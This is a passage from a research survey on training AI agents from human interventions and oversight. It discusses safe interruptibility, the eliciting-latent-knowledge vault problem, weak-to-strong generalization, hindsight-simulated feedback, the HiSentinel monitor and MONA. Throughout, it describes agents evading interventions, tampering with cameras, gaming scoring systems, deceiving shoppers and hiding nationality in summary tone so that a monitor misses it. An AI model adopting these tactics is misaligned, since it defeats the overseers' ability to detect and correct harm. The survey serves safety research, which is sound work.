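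A high rating directly rewards an answer for looking good, so an agent trained on ratings gains by being persuasive. When a supervisor doesn't intervene, the agent only avoids a penalty, so a harmful action must have some other advantage, such as earning more task reward or preventing interventions that a slower, safer action would attract. Raters can also spend several minutes on finished work, while a supervisor has to react in time. The RLHF results therefore show that training can exploit what people overlook, but not how large the effect would be for an agent trained on takeovers. Road Runner is closer to that case, although the overseer the agent exploited was a classifier rather than a person.

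### Agents that don't learn from being stopped

An agent can't learn to evade interventions if it doesn't learn from them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how to build such an agent. The paper describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, it learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to teach it that.

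An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of simple test environments, describes the goal as building agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. This requires more than being able to interrupt the agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible by adding an override, but that the override may change what the agent learns.

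Whether it does depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from the reward r and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

When a supervisor forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action in its estimate, so it assigns lower values to states where interruptions are common. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the supervisor allows it, so the interruption does not affect its estimate.

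Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with an agent that can earn a reward of 0.9 per step undisturbed, or 1 per step in a place where a supervisor may interrupt it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, these options are worth 1.8 and 2. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, the second is worth no more than 1.75, and an agent that takes account of interruptions chooses the first. Q-learning still learns to prefer the second, provided interruptions leave it enough freedom to explore. Sarsa can do the same if it uses the action it would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor forced. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be changed as easily.

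*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any situation where something changes an agent's actions. Methods that keep whichever policy earns the most reward may favor policies that evade oversight, either by steering toward situations with less of it, for instance by disabling an off switch, or by taking actions that don't trigger the override. Langlois and Everitt mention the failure of Saunders and colleagues' Blocker as the kind of problem that a better choice of algorithm could help avoid.

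However, safe interruptibility also prevents agents from learning safety from interventions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. People train agents on interventions because they don't have such a function. In the worked example, an agent that ignored interventions would value both harmful shortcuts at 0.3 and keep attempting both, so the supervisor would have to keep stopping the obvious one forever. In Road Runner, the agent would still have earned points for any death that the Blocker let through.

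Such an agent does make safety easier to measure in one respect, because it has no incentive to move from obvious harms to subtle ones. A change in its intervention rate is therefore less likely to come from harm that has become harder to see. Designers have to choose between using interventions to train the agent and keeping them as a measurement that training hasn't distorted. Researchers still treat safe interruptibility and learning from human overrides as separate problems. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, for example, lists them separately in its review of earlier work.

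*Parenting* (2019) offers a partial compromise, in which the agent learns from human feedback but receives no signal about actions that nobody viewed. In a small grid world, a supervisor penalized the agent for taking a shortcut, but only when present. An agent trained with the supervisor present behaved correctly in 96 of 100 trials after the supervisor left, and ran into a wall in the other four. The method avoids counting an absent supervisor's silence as approval. It doesn't help when a supervisor watches a harmful action and sees nothing wrong with it, because the agent then receives real approval for causing harm.

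## Whether agents generalize from noticed harm to unnoticed harm

An agent that has learned what harm is from other corrections could avoid a harmful action even when its supervisor approves of it. People learn this way. A trainee nurse whose colleagues correct her for leaving a bed rail down and for mixing up two charts may conclude that her job is to keep patients safe, and then question a dose that nobody warned her about. If agents generalize like this, learning from the harms people notice could help them avoid many that people miss.

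The rival hypothesis is that the agent learns to predict when people object. A nurse who had learned only that would keep the rails up and check the charts, but would still give a harmful dose if nobody recognized the danger.

### Two rules that fit the same record

Suppose a learner could adopt either of two rules for predicting interventions. The *harm rule* predicts an intervention on every harmful action. The *objection rule* predicts one only on the kinds of harmful action that the supervisor usually notices. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the supervisor stopped 180 of 200 obvious harms and 2 of 100 subtle ones. The rules then make these wrong predictions:

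| Kind of action | Harm rule | Objection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful (200) | 20 | 20 |
| Subtly harmful (100) | 98 | 2 |
| Harmless (9,700) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 118 | 22 |

If the record contains no subtle harms, the two rules make the same predictions and so fit equally well, however much data the designers collect. If it does contain them, the objection rule fits much better, because the harm rule wrongly predicts an objection each time the supervisor lets a subtle harm pass. The harm rule can therefore do no better than tie. Designers could produce a tie by removing the subtle harms from the record, but they would have to recognize them first.

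When several rules fit the record equally well, which one the agent learns depends on things outside the record, such as what the agent had already learned and which rule is easier for the network to learn.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the same problem for AI systems that answer questions. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, using plans too complicated for people to follow. A model predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. People judge the predicted video, and the AI picks a plan whose video looks good. Some plans look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage, so in some sense it has the information people need. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the model to report that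 information.

An obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions about what the model has worked out, and to train it on easy cases. A weaker AI could run the vault for a while, so that people understand everything it does and can see any tampering. However, two very different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly:

- The *direct translator* puts the model's own picture of the situation into human terms.
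- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers once a plan fools the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies the mistake.

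Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones, since translating what the model has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. But the training data can't guarantee an honest reporter rather than a human simulator, and they wanted a method that works even in the worst case.

For a supervised agent, the video corresponds to what the supervisor can see, and a plan that fools the camera corresponds to a harm the supervisor misses. The direct translator is like the harm rule, and the human simulator is like the objection rule. But interventions are a harder case than the vault. People in the vault example answer a question about the diamond, so a human simulator answers a different question from the one asked. An intervention record contains no question about harm, and its label is the objection itself. Saunders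 and colleagues defined a catastrophe by the overseer's judgment, so the objection rule is correct in their scheme.

The other difference is that the vault model must represent the tampering to predict the footage, whereas a robot policy trained on takeovers may not represent a subtle harm at all. In that case, the policy has no knowledge of the harm to elicit.

One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* looks for signs of the human simulator inside the network. A human simulator has to do much the same computation as a person, so designers could check how closely the reporter resembles a model known to predict human behavior. This would be awkward with interventions, because training against the resemblance would penalize the learner for fitting the labels it is trained on.

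### Weak models in place of human supervisors

Whether the better rule wins in practice is a question for experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak score.
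2. Train a large model on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one image-recognition test, the supervisor scored 56.6 percent, the large model trained on the supervisor's labels scored 64.2 percent, and the large model trained on correct labels scored 74.9 percent. The large model therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, a PGR of 0.42.

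The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. With ordinary training, the results differed a good deal by task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

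The last task is the most similar to learning from human objections, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

They could often improve on ordinary training by letting the large model trust itself. Their modified training objective minimizes

(1 − α) × (disagreement with the weak labels) + α × (disagreement with the model's own firm answers)

where α rises to as much as 0.75. On the language benchmarks, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80. It didn't help everywhere, and it relies on the student's own answers being good.

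The pattern of the supervisor's errors mattered as well as their number. When the researchers flipped correct labels at random, the student did much better than the labels it learned from. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it barely improved on the supervisor. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the weak label into each question, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. These two kinds of error are analogous to random and systematic misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found something similar with penalties for cheating. Simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, whose errors follow patterns.

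Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. Large models learn from human writing, so they may be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than those of a small model. The training text also contains many human answers to similar questions, which may make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The image test avoids the second problem because the large model had seen no classification labels before, and the model still recovered 42 percent of the gap.

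A simple classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal activations averaged 72 percent accuracy on a set of language tasks. This rose to 78 percent when the researchers first trained the large model on the weak labels, while full training on correct labels reached 82 percent. Training on the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to extract from the model's activations. Training an agent on a flawed intervention record might do the same for the concept of harm, and designers could then use a set of expert labels to find it.

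### Newer weak-to-strong results

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported almost complete recovery on a task much like the one with the worst results in 2023. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion at judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods and reached 0.97.

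That number partly reflects tuning to the test, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best-scoring one, and some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. Both models were also small. When the researchers applied two of the ideas to mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, a third idea gained half a point, which is within the noise.

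The idea Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried in production, which had scored 0.78 in the original test, is close to correcting for a recognition rate. It estimates how the supervisor's error rate depends on the features of each example, and combines that estimate with the strong model's own opinion. An intervention record lacks the information about these errors that the model's opinion provides. The researchers think the production result was disappointing because this opinion was too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect a better way of asking the model would have helped.

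Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study when weak supervision fails. They consider a supervisor that has mostly seen typical cases, such as cows on pasture and camels in the desert, and may judge partly by the background. They prove, for a simplified kind of regression, that a student model trained on enough of the supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor if unusual cases are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the proportions grows. Experiments on image classification agreed with the theory. An agent whose subtle harms rise from 1 percent of its actions to 40 percent, as in the earlier example, might create such a mismatch by itself.

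*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a student's errors are limited by how well its supervisor generalizes and how accurate the supervisor's confidence is. It also warns that training too long on weak labels makes the student overfit to them.

A strong model could have a high average PGR and still be unsafe. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes the possibility that a strong model behaves well in areas its supervisor knows about but misbehaves in areas unfamiliar to the supervisor. If the unfamiliar areas made up a small part of the test, the misbehavior would barely lower the average.

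### From easy cases to hard ones

In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor also labels the hard cases, often wrongly. This corresponds to an intervention record that includes subtle harms nobody stopped. Experiments on *easy-to-hard generalization* use correct labels, but only for easy cases. This corresponds to a record with no subtle harms, which the two rules fit equally well.

Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles. Models trained on easy puzzles also improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

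Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much the same pattern on six benchmarks. They estimated how hard each question was from the answers of more than 4,000 language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels, trained a model on one level at a time and tested it on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

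These findings conflict with some earlier ones, including a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues suggest that the earlier work overestimated generalization because it relied largely on human ideas of difficulty, which have little to do with what is hard for models. This mismatch is partly encouraging, because a harm that people miss may be an easy case for a model.

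The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained models only to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that imitation was the only method that did not help models trained on easy problems solve harder ones, while reinforcement learning helped most. But almost none of what the models learned carried over when the researchers presented the same procedure in a different form. An agent that learned to avoid harm in one format, such as a command on a screen, might not recognize the same harm in another.

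*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) seems more encouraging. Models trained only on grade-school mathematics scored within two points of models trained only on very hard problems, and models trained on a varied mixture generally did better than either. However, a teacher model guided training throughout, so the easy problems were not the only source of information.

*MetaLint* (2025) describes models that learned to find code faults an automatic checker detects easily, and then had to find harder ones that people had selected by hand. The training carried over to the hard faults when the prompt included the written rule that the code might break. When the researchers replaced the rules with a general request to find quality problems, a model trained on the same 50,000 examples scored zero. The scoring required the model to identify the kind of fault, which it could hardly be expected to do without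 the rules. Even so, an intervention record is more like the general request, because it shows where people objected but not which rule they had in mind. Asking supervisors to write down their reasons might therefore help.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers the best evidence that agents might generalize from noticed harm to unnoticed harm. A model solving number puzzles could cheat by editing files, and the researchers penalized it whenever it did. As they raised the penalty, cheating also fell on two programming benchmarks outside the training, from 38 to 15 percent on one and from 14 to 3 percent on the other. The experiment shows that correction can spread to new tasks, but not that it spreads to less visible kinds of cheating, because a simple comparison of files caught every instance during training.

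### What makes good generalization more likely

Generalization to unnoticed harm is most plausible when the prior policy already represents that harm. A language model trained on text about patient safety may need only a few corrections to apply that information, while a robot policy trained to copy demonstrations may have no representation of a cracked part. RIFT similarly depends on its prior policy.

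It also helps if noticed and unnoticed harms share a cause. Posting a customer's address in public and saving it in an unprotected file both come from carelessness with private data, so correcting an agent for the first could plausibly prevent the second. The scheduling function's error, merging two back-to-back classes, has a different cause from a crash, so correcting crashes would probably do little to prevent it.

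Agents are less likely to generalize from noticed harm to unnoticed harm when the labels contain systematic errors or when unnoticed harm earns reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models on preferences that favored a lie if an imperfect detector missed it. Some models became honest, while others learned to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more lies, when the model explored less, and when training kept the model close to an honest starting model.

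The effect of greater capability is hard to predict. A more capable model probably represents more kinds of harm, but it also predicts people better, which makes the objection rule easier to learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. Those supervisors were small models, though, so the trend may not hold for human errors.

### An experiment that would decide it for interventions

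A direct test would train an agent on interventions against obvious harms and then measure how often it commits subtle ones:

1. Choose a task, such as coding or proposing drug doses, in which experts can identify subtle harms with enough time and evidence.
2. Have ordinary supervisors watch the agent and record their interventions.
3. Remove every subtle harm from this record, using the experts' labels, and train one agent on what is left.
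4. Train a second agent on the complete record, in which most subtle harms appear as silences.
5. Train a third agent with the experts' labels for subtle harms included, as a ceiling.
6. Test all three, and the prior policy, on new situations that offer a chance to commit subtle harm.

The first agent tests what happens in a tie, and the second what happens when the labels favor the objection rule. A version of PGR would measure the result:

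share of the gap closed = (prior policy's rate − trained agent's rate) / (prior policy's rate − ceiling agent's rate)

where each rate is the share of these chances on which the agent commits the harm. If the prior policy does so 10 percent of the time, the ceiling agent 2 percent and the trained agent 8 percent, training on noticed harm has closed a quarter of the gap.

An agent could also score well by becoming timid and avoiding anything unfamiliar. The test should therefore include harmless actions that look alarming, which the designers would also keep out of the training data. The two rules then predict different behavior:

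| Action | Agent that avoids harm | Agent that avoids objections |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and looks alarming | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Harmful but looks fine | Avoids it | Takes it |
| Harmless but looks alarming | Takes it | Avoids it |
| Harmless and looks fine | Takes it | Takes it |

A timid agent would avoid many actions in all four rows and do its task badly.

Withholding subtle harms from training matches the situation designers face. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), whose tests are much like the vault, leaves tampering out of its trusted examples for a similar reason. Labeling tampering would require a further check, such as a person looking at the data, and the aim is to find methods that work even when that check can be fooled.

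The test still depends on the experts. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful responses by AI counselors, found that annotators agreed least about subtle behavior, such as quietly going along with a client's false belief, and concluded that even trained clinicians may overlook such harms.

No one appears to have published this experiment with human interventions. AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) proposes the closest one in *Does training against misalignment remove it?* He would start with a model that misbehaves often in deployment but only occasionally in testing, train it on the cases testers catch, and measure whether it then misbehaves less in deployment. He expects that it would, because a few examples can change a model's inclinations, while learning to hide better takes many. But he was unsure whether he would run the experiment. It would also test a different problem, in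 which people miss harm because the model behaves well while they watch, rather than because they fail to recognize it.

Clymer also discusses *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which found that training models not to game tasks in easily caught ways did not fully stop them from gaming tasks in ways that were harder to catch. He thinks it is unclear what this shows, because the models were still rewarded for the harder-to-catch gaming. An experiment on interventions would have the same problem if models were rewarded for a subtle shortcut, so researchers would need to run it once with that reward and once without.

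## Delayed harm: judging after the outcome and limiting long plans

Experts with enough time can find a subtle harm in a finished record, but only if the record already contains evidence of it. When a harm is delayed, the evidence appears after the last chance to prevent it, so the supervisor takes over too late or, if the run has already ended, not at all.

Coding agents often make the decisive error well before the failure becomes visible. In *Failure as a Process*, Xiangxin Zhao, Han Li and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 63,000 steps from 1,794 runs in which agents worked through a command line. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Jiangrui Zhao, Chenglong Li and colleagues (2026) report the timing for 1,184 failed runs. Half had made their decisive error by step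 7. Recovery became impossible around step 12, and the first visible failure came around step 16. Automatic monitors that read each run as it unfolded caught only 3.7 to 8.7 percent of failures before recovery became impossible.

### Late takeovers blame the wrong step

Suppose a supervisor takes over at step 16 of such a run, when the failure becomes visible. The agent's mistake was at step 7, but the training methods described earlier put the blame elsewhere:

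- HG-DAgger copies what the supervisor does from step 16 onward, so the agent learns nothing about step 7.
- The method of Spencer and colleagues, with its window of 15 steps, marks steps 1 to 15 as equally bad.
- RLIF gives its penalty of −1 to step 15.
- Res-HIL also penalizes step 15 most. With a first penalty of 0.1 that halves at each earlier step, step 7 would receive 0.0004, if the penalized stretch reached back that far.
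- If silence counts as approval, as Korkmaz and Bıyık assume, the supervisor approved step 7.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes a problem for methods that copy the supervisor: when supervisors intervene late, their demonstrations show how to recover after large errors have built up, but may never show how to correct a small error early. The paper proposes a method that tries to infer which actions in the window before a takeover led to it, without penalizing the others too heavily. The method needs some information about how late each intervention was.

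Given enough runs, reinforcement learning can also identify by itself which action led to a takeover. If runs without the error at step 7 rarely end in a takeover, the estimated value of that erroneous action falls below the value of the alternatives. This is how RIFT could cope with interventions that came 32 steps late in the simulated lander. However, this works only if the supervisor eventually takes over. When the evidence of harm appears after the run has ended, the record contains no takeovers, and the recognition rate for that harm is zero however attentive the supervisor was.

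### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

An obvious repair is to collect the feedback after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, though, and it means letting the harm happen. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the method Liang and colleagues tested on shopping advice, simulates the outcomes instead:

1. The chatbot advises a user.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy.
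3. A language model that serves as a simulator works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
4. An evaluator who has seen this outcome judges the advice.

Ordinary ratings reflect the *foresight value* of the advice, which is how well the user expects things to go. RLHS replaces it with the *hindsight value*, which is how well things go according to the simulator:

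foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible states s of the world. The user's state of mind after the conversation is z, and EU(s, z) is the utility they can expect if they act on z when the world is in state s. In the foresight value, b is the probability the user gives to s, which depends on what the chatbot told them. In the hindsight value, P is the probability the simulator assigns to s, and w is the simulator's information, which leaves out the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what the user does, but not the simulator's estimate of how that will turn out.

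For example, suppose a television has a 10 percent chance of having 8K resolution, but the chatbot's false claim makes the shopper 95 percent sure it does. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving the shop is worth 0. The false claim has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a hindsight value of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. After an honest answer, the shopper leaves, so both values are 0. The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer in immediate ratings but lower in hindsight ratings.

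Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulator's errors and the chatbot therefore gains nothing by trying to distort them. They are right that the chatbot no longer benefits from persuasion, but the simulator's errors can still reward bad advice. If the simulator wrongly gave the television a 60 percent chance of having 8K resolution, the false claim would score 0.20, higher than the honest answer.

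### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong products

In the main experiments, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, the evaluator and the simulator. True utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked a required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

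As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. These are the final results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

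Shoppers who relied on the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The smaller simulator was less accurate, but still accurate enough to make true utility positive.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 200 people, who each shopped for a product with a specified feature. Participants rated the service after choosing. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating.

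| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so these people's immediate feedback could not have shown which chatbot was giving them bad advice. The study is good evidence that people's judgments change once they know the outcome, but weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because both chatbots were trained on a language model's judgments. In a separate check, the language model preferred the same shop as the majority of people in all ten scenarios.

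### Harms that the simulation leaves out

The simulated outcome has to show the harm. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest possible price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it, and the simulation showed only whether it had adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal the cheaper model. By the formula above, true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The chatbot had stopped making false claims, but it could still leave out information without penalty.

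The same problem arises with more serious harms. If the simulator leaves out the damage a drug does to weak kidneys, its simulated patients will recover, and the evaluator will approve the prescription with more confidence than before.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two ways of advising by at most

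γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The largest possible difference over an unlimited time is (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), so γ^(N+1) is the share of it that the simulation could miss. If each step is a day and γ is 0.999, a simulation of one year could miss up to 69 percent. Longer simulations reduce this error but give the simulator more opportunities to be wrong about the world, which the formula does not count.

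Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated causes that act over a long period. For career advice, the alternative is to wait years for the real outcome, by which time many other things will have affected it.

### Training a monitor on how runs ended

When records of finished runs exist, designers can use the real outcomes. Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues do this with HiSentinel, a monitor that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Unlike the Blocker, HiSentinel learns from judgments that people and models made after seeing how each run turned out. It can allow an action, withhold it and suggest a correction, or pause the agent until a person supplies missing information.

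The training works as follows:

1. Collect decision points from recorded runs, each with the task, the history so far and the action the agent was about to take.
2. Have a strong language model, GPT-5.5, label each point after reading what happened next. Human reviewers then check the proposed interventions. They rejected 570 of 2,252, often because the agent was already correcting its own mistake.
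3. Train a large "teacher" model to judge whether an intervention was needed, with the rest of the run in view.
4. Train a small "student" model on the labels and on the teacher's probabilities, showing it only what was known before the action. The student imitates the teacher only where the teacher was right and seeing the outcome had made it more confident of the right answer.

The student is the finished monitor. Zhao and colleagues tested it with the coding agent Qwen3-Coder on 50 software tasks:

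| Monitor | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Student trained without a teacher | 17 |
| Student whose teacher did not see outcomes | 18 |
| Full HiSentinel | 22 |

On a second set of 100 tasks, from which the researchers had removed important details, the number solved rose from 23 to 33. A stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved less, from 30 to 33 on the first set and from 58 to 61 on the second.

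The monitor intervened 242 times in the 50 tasks. In the team's evaluation, 109 of these interventions were beneficial, 106 were neutral and 27 were harmful. The interventions saved eight runs that would have failed and caused one to fail that would have succeeded.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from showing the teacher the outcomes. That step accounts for the increase from 18 tasks to 22. But the full system also dropped from 22 tasks to 18 when the researchers reused stored calculations to save computing time, even though this changed few of the monitor's decisions. With only 50 tasks, small technical details could explain a difference of four. The comparison may also understate the value of hindsight, because all three versions of the student learned from labels that GPT-5.5 had assigned after reading what happened next.

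The errors that caused failures were hard to locate even in hindsight. On a separate collection of failed coding runs, the monitor identified the exact step of the earliest decisive error in 9.8 percent of cases, and came within one step in about 16 percent. The best competing method of the same size found the exact step in 3.9 percent. The task is hard partly because a recorded run shows what followed the agent's action, but not what would have followed a different one. The labels are therefore informed guesses about which interventions would have helped.

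HiSentinel also monitors for task failure rather than harm. Its labels depend on whether intervening would have made the agent more likely to complete its task, so a harmful action that helps complete the task is labeled as one to allow. Designers could use the same procedure for safety, but someone would first have to recognize the harm in the finished runs. The student monitor would also need a warning sign visible before the action. If harmful and harmless actions look identical at that point, knowing how past runs ended won't help it tell them apart.

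### Removing the reward for long plans

Some harmful plans may look good even after they have succeeded. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of training agents that is meant to work when nobody can detect the harm. It focuses on reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the early action because it credits each action with the rewards that follow.

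MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes that credit. The two methods choose the action a in state s that maximizes different quantities:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected later rewards
- MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this approval without observing the results of the action. An action that sets up a later hack gets no reward from the hack itself, and it gets approval only if it seems useful to the overseer. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

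The clearest test was Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both in the hole.

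Suppose the intended plan, pushing one box into the hole, takes 6 steps, and the hack, blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes, takes 15. The intended plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors the hack. In the MONA version, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. A step toward the hole leaves five more steps, so its approval is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while a detour toward the camera leaves seven, so its approval is 0.93. The agent steps toward the hole because the approval does not include the reward for the second box.

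With a standard learning algorithm, the two kinds of training gave these results:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that blocked the camera every time when training began. The agent stopped doing this after about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task.

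The percentages come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), and are based on data that the original team had released. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment, which uses a table of values instead of a neural network, but did not repeat the full training. The original result has therefore been only partly replicated.

In the original test, approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. In new experiments, Heath replaced that policy with classifiers that had learned from examples to predict intended and hacking behavior. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Nobody yet knows whether longer training with learned approval would produce a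 competent agent, a hacking one, or both.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well, and this longer planning made hacking more likely.

### What the agent gives up

Another of the team's tests measures the loss in performance. A language model summarizes a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application based on its own summary. In the invented data, the applicant's finances predict the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. The model earns 1 for a decision that matches the data and loses 1 otherwise, so its best average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality and 1 if it uses it.

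The MONA agent earned a reward of about 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more by writing summaries that described similar finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality did not detect this.

In this test, the agent lost reward that the designers didn't want it to have. In other cases MONA would give up something valuable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought it was better to watch those systems for reward hacking and correct it.

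### When seeing the outcome makes things worse

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan test to argue against hindsight feedback, naming RLHS as an example. They made approval depend on the decision a fixed copy of the model reached after reading the summary. The agent still optimized only one step at a time, but it went back to conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, because those summaries led to decisions that earned more. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

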